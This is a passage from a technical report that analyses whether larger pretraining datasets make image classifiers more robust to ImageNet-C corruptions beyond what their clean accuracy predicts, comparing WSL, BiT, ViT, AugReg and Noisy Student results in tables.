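| BiT-M, ResNet-152x4 | ImageNet-21k | 85.2 | −0.3 | 67.3 | +2.4 |

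The appendix has no corruption result for NoisyStudent. Every other value in the last column is between −2 and +3 points, and standard models are typically about 3 points off the line, so none of these networks clearly stands out. By contrast, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images, is about 14 points above the line.

The two columns of effective robustness also differ. The JFT-300M network is slightly below the trend on ImageNetV2 and above it on corruptions, while the widest WSL model is above the trend on ImageNetV2 but only level with it on corruptions. Across all the non-standard models, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2, so a small gain on one is little evidence of a gain on the other.

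The fit also predicts most of the gain in Orhan's ResNeXt pair. In this testbed, changing from ImageNet-1k to Instagram data raises accuracy on corruptions from 49.7% to 60.8%, and the trend predicts 7.7 of those 11.1 points from the rise in clean accuracy. Much of the remaining 3.5 is due to the weak baseline, since the ImageNet-1k network is 1.4 points below the trend line. The 64x4d ResNeXt-101, also trained only on ImageNet-1k, is 1.8 points above it. Compared with that network, the narrowest WSL model gains 8.8 points on corruptions, and the trend predicts 8.4 of them.

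Orhan found that more data lowered corruption error by more per point of clean accuracy than extra width did. This may be because widening the WSL models helped unusually little, rather than because the Instagram data helped unusually much. From the narrowest WSL model to the widest, accuracy on corrupted images rises by 1.7 points per point of clean accuracy, compared with about 2.5 across standard models. Starting from the 64x4d network, the change of data gives about 2.3 points, close to the trend there.

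Comparing individual models with similar clean accuracy leads to the same conclusion without a fitted line. NASNet-A-Large and PNASNet-5-Large are convolutional networks designed by automated search and trained only on ImageNet-1k. Their clean accuracies are 82.5% and 82.7%, about the same as the narrowest WSL model's 82.7%. On corrupted images they reach 61.7% and 61.8%, slightly better than that WSL model's 60.8%. An EfficientNet-B6 matches the next WSL model on both clean images (84.1% against 84.2%) and corrupted ones (63.4% against 63.2%). These networks differ in architecture and training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, but it shows that a network can reach these WSL models' accuracy on corruptions without a billion extra photos.

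The gain still matters in practice. Someone who needs a classifier for blurry photos cares about getting 61% of them right instead of 50%, whether or not the trend predicts that improvement. Also, saying that clean accuracy explains the gain means that it predicts the gain, not that it causes it. Extra data could improve a network's features in a way that raises clean and corrupted accuracy together, and effective robustness would then be zero even though the data caused both gains.

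### The meta-analysis of Djolonga et al.

Djolonga and colleagues evaluated 39 models on 23 robustness metrics to test how much information each metric adds about a model once its ImageNet accuracy is known. The models fell into 12 groups, including EfficientNets, BiT networks and networks trained partly on unlabeled images. For each metric, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a model's group from its ImageNet accuracy and that metric, and compared it with a classifier that used only ImageNet accuracy.

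Most metrics improved the predictions very little. Those derived from ImageNet, including ImageNet-C, helped the least. Metrics based on other datasets or on video helped somewhat more. The best pair was ObjectNet and the video test YouTube-BB, although other pairs did about as well within the margin of error.

They also fitted each metric to ImageNet accuracy and looked for patterns in the variation that accuracy did not explain. Only one pattern was stronger than expected by chance. There may therefore be some shared robustness beyond accuracy, but not many separate kinds that could be distinguished using the 23 metrics.

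This is indirect evidence about pretraining data, because it comes from guessing a model's group rather than measuring the effect of its data. A real gain on corruptions could be too small or too irregular to improve the guess. Djolonga and colleagues acknowledge that, with 39 models, the result also depends on which ones they chose. Still, if large datasets reliably gave a big extra gain on corrupted images, ImageNet-C should have been more useful for distinguishing models that differ in training data.

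### Corruptions that don't follow one line

Everything above assumes that clean accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted images along a single line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) tested this kind of prediction with more than 3,000 trained models and a range of test sets. Its corruption results are for CIFAR-10-C, which applies similar corruptions to CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes. It used the probit, which is similar to the logit.

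The line relating clean to corrupted accuracy fits some corruptions very well. For fog, R² is 0.990 across 790 models, and for brightness it is 0.940 across 519. The main exception is Gaussian noise, where networks with similar clean accuracy can differ a lot in their accuracy on noisy images. Miller and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on a simplified model of the data, in which the fit depends on how a shift changes the covariance of the images (how their features vary together). In this model, noise changes the covariance in a way that weakens the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy.

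Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, so an average over all 15 can mix corruptions that follow the trend with others that don't. A network could gain a lot on noise and nothing on fog, or the reverse, and have the same average. CIFAR-10 results may not carry over exactly to ImageNet, but on ImageNet, too, the fit is looser for corruptions (0.92) than for ImageNetV2.

Miller and colleagues' other results mostly support the accuracy view. Training on anywhere from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 moved networks along the line but not off it, both for a newly collected test set and for fog, and so did training for longer. But the larger training sets only added images of the same kind, whereas Instagram and JFT-300M add images of other kinds. Networks pretrained on a different dataset, ImageNet, stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and for satellite images, but followed a clearly different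 one for animal photos from automatic cameras.

Clean accuracy can also change for reasons that have little to do with corruption. For example, FixRes fine-tunes a network to match how test images are cropped and scaled, often at a higher resolution. In Taori and colleagues' appendix, a ResNet-50 with FixRes reaches 79.1% on clean images and 43.3% on corrupted ones. DPN-98, another standard model, has nearly the same clean accuracy (79.2%) but reaches 51.8% on corrupted images. This 8.5-point difference is larger than the entire spread among the networks in the table above.

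FixRes had a similar effect on the widest WSL model. Clean accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.4%, but accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 65.5% to 65.7%. The model's effective robustness therefore fell from zero to about −2, although it handled corrupted images no worse than before. The likely reason, according to Djolonga and colleagues, is that ImageNet-C images are already cropped to 224 pixels, so enlarging them adds no information. BiT's standard fine-tuning already includes a similar resolution adjustment, so the BiT-M networks may look less robust in the table than they would if the line were based on networks with the same adjustment.

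### Networks trained on other data

The baseline comes from networks trained on ImageNet-1k, and the clean test images also come from ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this setup is misleading for networks trained on other data. Such a network tends to score lower on ImageNet than its general ability would suggest. The baseline then predicts low accuracy on the shifted images, which the network easily exceeds.

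Shi and colleagues compared ordinary ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, which contains 15 million captioned photos. CLIP models learn to match pictures with text, and these were not trained on ImageNet. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet accuracy was the baseline, but the ImageNet models did when the baseline was accuracy on a YFCC test set. Both comparisons used the same networks and the same shifted images.

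Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two test sets at once, one for each kind of training data:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x,y))=w_{x}\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_{y}\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b$$

Here x and y are a network's accuracies on the two test sets, so the baseline is a plane instead of a line. In a comparison of 148 networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, the ImageNet networks had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. This average fell to 0.6 points when the baseline included both accuracies, so most of the apparent robustness had come from the choice of baseline.

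If the same bias affects the WSL and BiT models, it makes them look more robust than they are, which would strengthen the case for clean accuracy. The bias is probably smaller for these models because, unlike Shi and colleagues' YFCC models, they were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k and could adapt to its images and classes. ImageNet-C also consists of corrupted copies of the clean validation images, so any remaining mismatch should lower both clean and corrupted accuracy. However, Shi and colleagues tested only natural shifts. Applying their correction to the WSL and BiT models would require test sets drawn from Instagram and JFT-300M, which outside researchers can't assemble.

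### Above the highest standard accuracy

The most accurate standard model in Taori and colleagues' table is an EfficientNet-B7 at 84.7%. The two widest WSL models and the largest BiT-M network are slightly above that, so the fitted line only has to be extended a little to cover them. BiT-L, at 87.5%, is well outside the range, and networks near 90% are even further outside it. The line predicts about 71% accuracy on corrupted images at BiT-L's clean accuracy and 78% at a clean accuracy of 90%, but no standard model in the testbed is accurate enough to check either prediction.

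Taori and colleagues estimate the line's uncertainty by refitting it 1,000 times on random resamples of the models. This measures how far a straight line might shift, but not whether the relationship stays straight at higher accuracies. There is some sign that it bends upward, because all ten standard models above 82.5% clean accuracy are on or above the line for corruptions, by about 2 points on average. If the trend keeps bending, the line will underestimate the corruption accuracy to expect from more accurate networks, and they will seem more robust than they are.

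The bend may have another cause, because six of those ten models were trained with AutoAugment or RandAugment, which apply automatically chosen distortions to the training images. These recipes could raise accuracy on corruptions by themselves, yet Taori and colleagues count the networks as standard. Removing all ten networks in the fit that used either recipe lowers the line at high accuracies and raises the WSL models' effective robustness by about a point, to between +1 and +3. The gain is still small, but the most accurate standard network left in the fit reaches only 83.7%, so the line must be extrapolated for three of the four WSL models instead of two. For networks as accurate as BiT-L, comparing the same architecture pretrained on different datasets is safer than relying on the line.

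## Comparing matched models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M

Bhojanapalli and colleagues published the accuracies of ResNets and ViTs that Google had pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M, so the same architecture can be compared across datasets. A network pretrained on more data should do better on corrupted images than an ImageNet-1k network with the same clean accuracy if the data adds robustness of its own, but only about as well if clean accuracy explains the gain.

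### Clean and corrupted accuracy

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested five BiT ResNets and four ViTs pretrained on each of the three datasets, and a fifth ViT pretrained on each of the two larger ones. All 29 networks were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H have 86, 307 and 632 million parameters, and the number after the slash in a ViT's name is the side length of a patch in pixels. Each table cell gives clean accuracy and then average accuracy on ImageNet-C, in percent.

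| Network | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | 76.8 / 46.1 | 80.1 / 53.0 | 79.0 / 51.3 |
| ResNet-101x1 | 78.0 / 50.2 | 82.4 / 58.1 | 81.6 / 59.0 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 80.0 / 51.1 | 84.1 / 59.9 | 84.9 / 64.2 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 80.3 / 53.4 | 84.5 / 63.1 | 86.3 / 69.2 |
| ResNet-152x4 | 80.4 / 54.5 | 84.8 / 65.3 | 87.3 / 73.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 73.4 / 48.8 | 81.3 / 62.8 | 80.7 / 62.8 |
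| ViT-B/16 | 77.9 / 52.2 | 84.0 / 65.8 | 84.1 / 67.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 71.2 / 47.7 | 81.0 / 65.1 | 84.4 / 70.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 76.5 / 49.3 | 85.1 / 70.0 | 87.1 / 76.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 85.1 / 71.1 | 88.3 / 78.7 |

Accuracy on corrupted images improves substantially with larger pretraining datasets. ResNet-152x4 rises from 54.5% with ImageNet-1k to 65.3% with ImageNet-21k and 73.4% with JFT-300M. Its accuracy on clean images also rises, from 80.4% to 84.8% and 87.3%. Duplicated test images probably contribute little to these gains, because Kolesnikov and colleagues removed all images in their test sets from JFT-300M before pretraining, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues did the same for the ViTs.

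More pretraining data doesn't help every network. ResNet-50x1 does worse on both clean and corrupted images when pretrained on JFT-300M than on ImageNet-21k. Kolesnikov and colleagues had already noticed the drop on clean images, and warned that someone who tested only this network might conclude that more data doesn't help.

Pretraining ResNet-101x1 on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet-21k lowers its accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points but raises it on corrupted images by 0.9. Higher clean accuracy can't explain that gain, although a difference this small between two individual networks could be due to chance.

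### The effective robustness of the ResNets

The five ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-1k can serve as the baseline for effective robustness because they share an architecture family and fine-tuning recipe with the ResNets pretrained on more data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues did not do this calculation. The fits and differences below are this report's own calculations from their figures.

The calculation has four steps:

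1. Convert the clean and corrupted accuracies of the five ImageNet-1k ResNets to logits.
2. Fit a straight line to the five points by least squares.
3. Put another network's clean accuracy into the line to get its predicted accuracy on corrupted images.
4. Subtract the prediction from the accuracy the network actually reached.

Using the unrounded accuracies, the line is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{predicted ImageNet-C accuracy})=1.2475\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{clean accuracy})-1.6207$$

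The ResNet-152x4 pretrained on JFT-300M has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and the logit of that is ln(0.873/0.127), or 1.9277. The line gives 1.2475 × 1.9277 − 1.6207 = 0.7841, which converts back to an accuracy of 68.66%. The network actually reached 73.41%, so its effective robustness is about 4.8 points.

The next table gives the same difference for every network, in percentage points. The last column is the change from ImageNet-1k to JFT-300M.

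| Network | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | −0.7 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101x1 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +3.1 | +1.8 |
| ResNet-50x3 | −1.6 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +2.8 |
| ResNet-101x3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +2.9 | +2.8 |
| ResNet-152x4 | +1.0 | +2.5 | +4.8 | +3.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +8.6 | +1.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | +3.4 | +4.9 | +6.4 | +2.9 |
| ViT-L/32 | +9.8 | +10.3 | +9.0 | −0.8 |
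| ViT-L/16 | +3.0 | +6.5 | +7.8 | +4.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | +7.6 | +7.6 | – |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k makes the ResNets little more robust than their gain in clean accuracy predicts. Their accuracy on corrupted images rises by 8.8 points on average, and the line predicts all but 0.5 points of that gain. They end up between 1.4 points below and 2.5 points above the line, which is close to the scatter of the ImageNet-1k ResNets.

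JFT-300M does somewhat better. All five ResNets pretrained on it are 0.5 to 4.8 points above the line, and each is further above it than the same network pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The average gain on corrupted images is 12.3 points, of which the line predicts 9.9. On this estimate, about four fifths of the gain comes with the higher clean accuracy.

The ImageNet-21k result agrees well with Taori and colleagues' testbed, where the same five networks ranged from 2.0 points below the line to 2.4 points above it. ResNet-50x3 was lowest and ResNet-152x4 highest there too. The two baselines have little in common, so the small result for ImageNet-21k probably isn't due to the choice of line.

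### How much the result depends on the line

Five networks are very few for a fit, and their clean accuracies range only from 76.8% to 80.4%, while the most accurate JFT-300M ResNet reaches 87.3%. Most of the predictions are therefore extrapolations, and a small change in slope would greatly change those for the most accurate models.

Refitting the line with one of the five networks left out gives a slope between 0.92 and 1.38, depending on the network, and an effective robustness between +2.8 and +8.7 points for the JFT-300M ResNet-152x4. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the line at 87.3% clean accuracy runs from about 56% to 79%. The observed 73.4% is inside this interval, so this fit alone can't rule out that the extra gain is zero.

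A second fit avoids most of the extrapolation by using all 15 ResNets. It consists of three parallel lines, one for each pretraining dataset, and the distance between them is the difference in accuracy on corrupted images at the same clean accuracy. The common slope is 1.44, close to the 1.41 for the standard models in Taori and colleagues' testbed. At around 65% accuracy on corrupted images, the JFT-300M line is about 1.1 points above the ImageNet-1k line, and the ImageNet-21k line is about 0.7 points below it. Both differences have a standard error of about one point, so neither is clearly different from zero.

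This estimate is more stable than the first, but it may be too low. Within each dataset, the more accurate ResNets are mostly the larger ones, so the slope partly reflects the effect of size. At a given clean accuracy, the network pretrained on more data tends to be smaller. If size improves robustness beyond its effect on accuracy, this size difference would hide part of the benefit of more data.

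The same problem shows up when two networks have nearly equal clean accuracy. ResNet-50x3 pretrained on JFT-300M reaches 84.9%, and ResNet-152x4 pretrained on ImageNet-21k reaches 84.8%. The JFT-300M network is slightly less accurate on corrupted images, at 64.2% against 65.3%, but it also has far fewer parameters, at 207 million against 965 million.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested the networks on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet-1k classes. In this pair, the smaller JFT-300M network got 55.4% right and the larger ImageNet-21k network only 39.7%. Even ResNet-50x1, which JFT-300M made worse on clean and corrupted images, improved on ImageNet-R from 26.8% to 35.5%. So pretraining data can greatly change accuracy on unusual images even when clean accuracy doesn't improve. For these ResNets, it did so on artistic renditions but hardly at all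 on images altered by noise, blur, weather and compression.

### Vision Transformers

Even when pretrained on ImageNet-1k alone, the four ViTs exceed the ResNet line's predictions by 3.0 to 9.8 points, with an average of 6.0. With JFT-300M, their average advantage is 8.0 points, so about three quarters of it was already present without the larger dataset. Someone comparing a JFT-300M ViT with an ImageNet-1k ResNet would wrongly attribute all of this advantage to the data.

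Two of the ImageNet-1k networks show the difference without a fitted line. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x1 have almost the same clean accuracy, 77.9% and 78.0%, but the ViT is 2.0 points better on corrupted images. The advantage appears with more data as well. Pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 beats ResNet-50x3 by 6.0 points on corrupted images, although its clean accuracy is 0.1 points lower. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) likewise concludes that ViT clearly outperforms BiT, using six ImageNet test sets, and examines both large-scale pretraining and the attention mechanism as possible reasons. (Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different patches.)

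The training recipe could also account for some of the advantage. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their ImageNet-1k ViTs for 300 passes through the data, with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Kolesnikov and colleagues trained their ResNets for 90 passes with a different optimizer and much weaker weight decay. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training.

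With every dataset, ViTs with 32-pixel patches are further above the line than ViTs of the same size with 16-pixel patches, but they can still be less accurate on corrupted images. With JFT-300M, ViT-L/32 is 9.0 points above the line and classifies 70.9% of corrupted images correctly, while ViT-L/16 is 7.8 points above it and classifies 76.1% correctly. The larger patches reduce clean accuracy, which lowers the accuracy that the line predicts on corrupted images.

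Comparing versions of the same ViT helps show the effect of data. Moving from ImageNet-1k to JFT-300M changed the distance from the line by between −0.8 and +4.8 points. The average change was +2.0 points, about a tenth of the ViTs' average gain of 19.9 points on corrupted images. Here too, the result depends on the slope. If the line has the slope of 1.41 from the larger testbed and passes through the average of the five ImageNet-1k ResNets, the changes range from −3.7 to +2.2 points and average about zero.

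The ViT-B/16 comparison hardly depends on the slope, because clean accuracy is almost the same with the two larger datasets (84.0% and 84.1%). Accuracy on corrupted images is 1.9 points higher with JFT-300M than with ImageNet-21k. For ViT-B/32, JFT-300M lowers clean accuracy by about half a point and leaves corrupted accuracy unchanged. Both results are consistent with JFT-300M having a small extra benefit over ImageNet-21k, perhaps one or two points.

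### The reading of Bhojanapalli et al.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that networks that are more accurate on clean images are generally also more accurate on the altered ones, and that ViTs benefit especially from large pretraining datasets. They say the size of the dataset has a "fundamental effect" on the robustness of ViTs.

In the table, the first conclusion mostly holds within each model family but is less reliable across families. For example, ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet-1k is 3.4 points less accurate than ResNet-50x1 on clean images but 2.6 points more accurate on corrupted ones.

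The second conclusion is right about the raw scores. From ImageNet-1k to JFT-300M, the four ViTs gained 19.9 points on corrupted images and the ResNets 12.3. But the ViTs also gained twice as much on clean images, 9.4 points against 4.7. They had more to gain because they do poorly on small datasets. A convolutional network treats nearby pixels as related from the start, while a ViT has to learn most of this from data. With ImageNet-1k, ViT-L/16 is less accurate than the smaller ViT-B/16 on both clean and corrupted images. A larger dataset fixes this general weakness of ViTs, which improves their accuracy on corrupted images as well as clean ones.

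Bhojanapalli and colleagues write that ViTs pretrained on little data are less robust than ResNets of comparable size, yet the same ViTs have positive effective robustness. The two findings are compatible because the first compares accuracy on corrupted images directly, while effective robustness accounts for accuracy on clean images. ViT-L/16 is less accurate than ResNet-101x3 on corrupted images (49.3% versus 53.4%), but it is also nearly four points less accurate on clean images, so the line predicts a lower score for it.

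*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) also found that ImageNet-21k pretraining significantly improved robustness for both convolutional networks and transformers. It helped more than self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels. Both views predict this raw gain, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

### What the scores measure

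Bhojanapalli and colleagues average the corrupted accuracies in the table over 95 versions of the images: 75 from the usual 15 corruptions and 20 from four extra ones (Gaussian blur, saturation, spatter and speckle noise). These figures are plain accuracies, not mCE, so they can't be compared with Orhan's scores.

Most of the networks take images of 384 pixels a side, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues resized every image to fit the network being tested. As with FixRes, the higher resolution adds detail to clean photos but not to ImageNet-C images. This probably widens the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy for all of these networks, but it should matter less when comparing the same architecture across pretraining datasets.

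The clean accuracies are slightly uncertain. Kolesnikov and colleagues report 81.3% for the ImageNet-1k ResNet-152x4, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 80.4%. Using Kolesnikov and colleagues' figures for this network lowers the slope of the five-network line to 1.11 and puts the JFT-300M version 6.3 points above the line instead of 4.8. A 0.9-point difference in one network's accuracy therefore changes the result by 1.5 points, which is more than the average effect of ImageNet-21k.

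The networks also differ in how long they trained. The ResNets made 90 passes through ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k and 40 through JFT-300M, or roughly 0.1, 1.3 and 12 billion training examples respectively. The comparison therefore holds the architecture fixed but changes dataset size and training length together. Djolonga and colleagues varied the two separately and found that longer training on a small dataset did little to improve a ResNet's performance on ImageNet-C, so the combined effect is probably mostly due to the data.

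### Why the Instagram gain looked larger

Orhan's comparison suggested a much bigger effect of data than the BiT ResNets show. Corruption error fell by roughly 4 points for each point of clean accuracy gained in Orhan's comparison, but by 2.2 points for the BiT ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 2.6 points for those pretrained on JFT-300M.

Most of this difference probably comes from Orhan's weak baseline, since the better ImageNet-1k ResNeXt-101 gives a ratio of about 2.3, in line with BiT. A weak baseline is less likely to distort the BiT comparison because one team trained all the ResNets with similar recipes, and because one odd network has less effect on a comparison of five pairs than on a comparison of one.

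Some difference may remain. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, the narrowest WSL model and the ImageNet-21k ResNet-101x1 have almost the same clean accuracy (82.7% and 82.5%), but the WSL model is 2.5 points more accurate on corrupted images. The resolution adjustment in BiT's fine-tuning may explain most of this gap, because FixRes lowered the widest WSL model's effective robustness by about 2 points.

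The Instagram images could also prepare models for corruptions better than Google's JFT-300M does. The Instagram dataset is about three times as large, and it consists of users' own photos, which may already include blur, filters and heavy compression. Size alone is a weak explanation, since JFT-300M has about twenty times as many images as ImageNet-21k but moved the ResNets only about 2 points further above the line. Testing the effect of image content would require pretraining the same architecture with the same recipe on Instagram and JFT-300M, but both datasets are private.

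## How much is due to augmentation, model size and training length

Published networks with more pretraining data usually differ from their predecessors in other ways too. They may have more parameters, train for longer or learn from more heavily distorted images, and any of these can reduce errors on corrupted images without additional training images. The BiT and ViT comparisons held the architecture fixed, but few other networks are available in versions matched this way.

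### AugReg compared with larger datasets

Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) studied AugReg, short for augmentation and regularization, in *How to train your ViT?*. The augmentation randomly alters training images using RandAugment's distortions and Mixup, which blends two images and their labels. The regularization consists of dropout and stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole layers during training.

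*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) lists the accuracies of five ViT-B/16 networks after training on ImageNet-1k and before the further fine-tuning that the paper mainly studies.

| Pretraining data | Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | AugReg | 79.2 | 56.0 |
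| ImageNet-21k | Plain | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet-21k | AugReg | 84.5 | 66.5 |
| OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | CLIP | 85.3 | 62.6 |
| LAION-2B, about 2 billion captioned web images | CLIP | 85.5 | 63.0 |

Adding AugReg to ImageNet-21k pretraining raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8.2 points with no new images. Switching from ImageNet-21k without AugReg to LAION-2B, which has more than 100 times as many images, raised it by only 4.7 points. The LAION-2B network is 1.0 point more accurate than the ImageNet-21k network with AugReg on clean images, but 3.5 points less accurate on corrupted ones. The comparisons with LAION-2B don't isolate the effect of dataset size, because CLIP pretraining uses captions instead of class labels.

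A larger dataset sometimes helps more than augmentation. With AugReg in both networks, going from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k added 10.5 points on corrupted images, more than AugReg did. But it also raised clean accuracy by 5.3 points, about twice as much as AugReg (2.7). Based on these clean gains and the slope of 1.41 from Taori and colleagues' testbed, the predicted improvement on corrupted images is 11.9 points for the larger dataset and 6.4 for AugReg. The larger dataset fell 1.4 points short of its prediction, and AugReg exceeded its own by 1.8. Both differences are small for comparisons of single networks.

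A difference in training recipe can also hide an effect of data. In the first two rows of the table, the network trained on ten times as many images does only 2.3 points better on ImageNet-C because it lacks AugReg.

According to Hwang and colleagues, the AugReg network beats the LAION-2B network on ImageNet-C because AugReg includes several of the test corruptions, such as brightness and contrast. This overlap can explain only part of AugReg's benefit. An average gain of 8.2 points across 15 corruptions totals 123 points. If brightness and contrast accounted for all of it, each would have to improve by about 62 points. That isn't possible for brightness, which is so mild that the plain network must already get most of those images right. Training on varied distortions probably also helps with corruptions the network has never seen.

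### Trading augmentation and training time for data

Steiner and colleagues pretrained ViTs with 28 combinations of augmentation, regularization and weight decay. They trained for 300 passes through ImageNet-1k, and for either 30 or 300 passes through ImageNet-21k. Since ImageNet-21k is about ten times as large, 30 passes through it take roughly as much computation as 300 through ImageNet-1k. The table gives the clean accuracy (%), after fine-tuning at 384 pixels, of the network that did best in validation during pretraining. The JFT-300M figures come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who did not use AugReg.

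| Network | ImageNet-1k, 300 passes | ImageNet-21k, 30 passes | ImageNet-21k, 300 passes | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 83.7 | – |
| ViT-B/32 | 76.6 | 78.7 | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 77.2 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 87.1 |

Steiner and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that well-chosen augmentation and regularization raise clean accuracy about as much as ten times more data does. A ViT-B/16 with long pretraining on ImageNet-21k is 1.3 points more accurate than one pretrained on JFT-300M. ViT-L/16 reaches 87.1%, level with JFT-300M, when the network is chosen by its accuracy on ImageNetV2. It scored lower when chosen on the original validation images, which came from the ImageNet-1k training set and which Steiner and colleagues found favored networks that had memorized them.

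Augmentation and training length are hard to separate in these results. With 30 passes through ImageNet-21k, AugReg hurt all but the largest networks. With 300 passes, it helped more of them but still hurt the smaller ones. If the AugReg network in the ImageNet-C comparison trained for longer than the plain one, part of its 8.2-point gain may come from the longer training. Djolonga and colleagues also found that longer training helped ResNets much more on ImageNet-C when there were more training images.

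Pretraining data and augmentation can have different effects even when they lead to similar clean accuracy. Steiner and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k with the same amount of computation, then compared them on 19 other image tasks. The ImageNet-21k networks did significantly better, even where the difference on ImageNet-1k was unclear. They therefore recommend choosing the network with more data over the one with more augmentation when the two perform about equally. They didn't test on ImageNet-C, and the "ten times more data" rule may not hold there.

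### Noisy Student

Noisy Student combines extra images with heavy augmentation, but ignores the labels on the extra images. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained it as follows:

1. Train a "teacher" network on the labeled ImageNet-1k images.
2. Use the teacher to predict labels for undistorted images from JFT-300M.
3. Train a "student" network, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets of images. During this training, apply RandAugment, dropout and stochastic depth.
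4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The teacher labels undistorted images and the student is trained on distorted versions of them, so the student learns to predict the same label despite the distortion. The best network, an EfficientNet-L2 with 480 million parameters, went through three rounds of this training.

| EfficientNet-L2 | Image size (pixels) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | mCE |
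|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only | 224 | 62.6 | 47.5 |
| Noisy Student | 224 | 76.5 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-1k only | 299 | 66.6 | 42.5 |
| Noisy Student | 299 | 77.8 | 28.3 |

Clean accuracy rose from 85.5% to 88.4%. Using the same slope of 1.41, this rise predicts about 8 of the 13.9 points gained on corrupted images at 224 pixels, and 7.5 of the 11.2 gained at 299. The remaining 4 to 6 points exceed the gains beyond the trend for most networks in the earlier comparisons. The estimate is rough, partly because the 88.4% includes a final adjustment to higher resolution that Xie and colleagues left out of the ImageNet-C tests.

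These scores show that a network can gain a lot of robustness from extra images without using their original labels, but the effect of the images can't be separated from that of the teacher's predictions, the distorted inputs and the several rounds of training. Xie and colleagues also selected images that an ImageNet-1k classifier classified with some confidence, and repeated images in rare classes. The result therefore applies to 81 million different images chosen to resemble the ImageNet-1k classes, rather than to JFT-300M as a whole.

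"Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification" tested the effect of noise (augmentation, dropout and stochastic depth) separately, but only on clean images. Training with 130 million unlabeled images, counting repeats, raised the accuracy of an EfficientNet-B5 from 84.0% to 85.1%. Without noise on the unlabeled images, accuracy was 84.3%, so about three quarters of the gain depended on the noise. If the same is true on ImageNet-C, most of the benefit there comes from combining the unlabeled images with noise rather than from the images alone. Checking this would require the mean corruption error (mCE) of a student trained without the noise.

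Even the EfficientNet-L2 trained without extra data comes close to the widest WSL model, with a clean accuracy of 85.5% against 85.4% and an mCE at 224 pixels of 47.5 against 45.7. Xie and colleagues add that the WSL models' training included brightness and contrast changes, so those models had also trained on something like two of the test corruptions.

### The same network with and without ImageNet-21k

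Pairs of networks with the same architecture and a similar training recipe give a better estimate of the effect of data. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) gives clean accuracy and mCE for 13 such pairs at 224 pixels. ConvNeXt and ConvFormer are convolutional networks, Swin is a transformer that applies attention within small windows, and CAFormer combines convolutions with attention.

The fifth column is the fall in mCE divided by the gain in clean accuracy. The last column estimates how many more points of accuracy on corrupted images each pair gained than its clean accuracy predicts, again with a slope of 1.41. This estimate approximates average error as mCE times AlexNet's average error of 78.9%, which is off by less than 0.3 points for the four EfficientNet-L2 results above.

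| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy, 1k → 21k (%) | mCE, 1k → 21k | mCE drop per clean point | Gain beyond prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 82.1 → 82.9 | 53.2 → 52.3 | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 83.1 → 84.6 | 51.2 → 45.6 | 3.7 | +0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 46.8 → 41.9 | 2.5 | −1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 84.3 → 86.8 | 46.6 → 38.3 | 3.3 | +0.2 |
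| Swin-B | 88 | 83.5 → 85.2 | 54.4 → 42.0 | 7.3 | +5.4 |
| ConvFormer-S18 | 27 | 83.0 → 83.7 | 51.7 → 47.5 | 6.0 | +1.6 |
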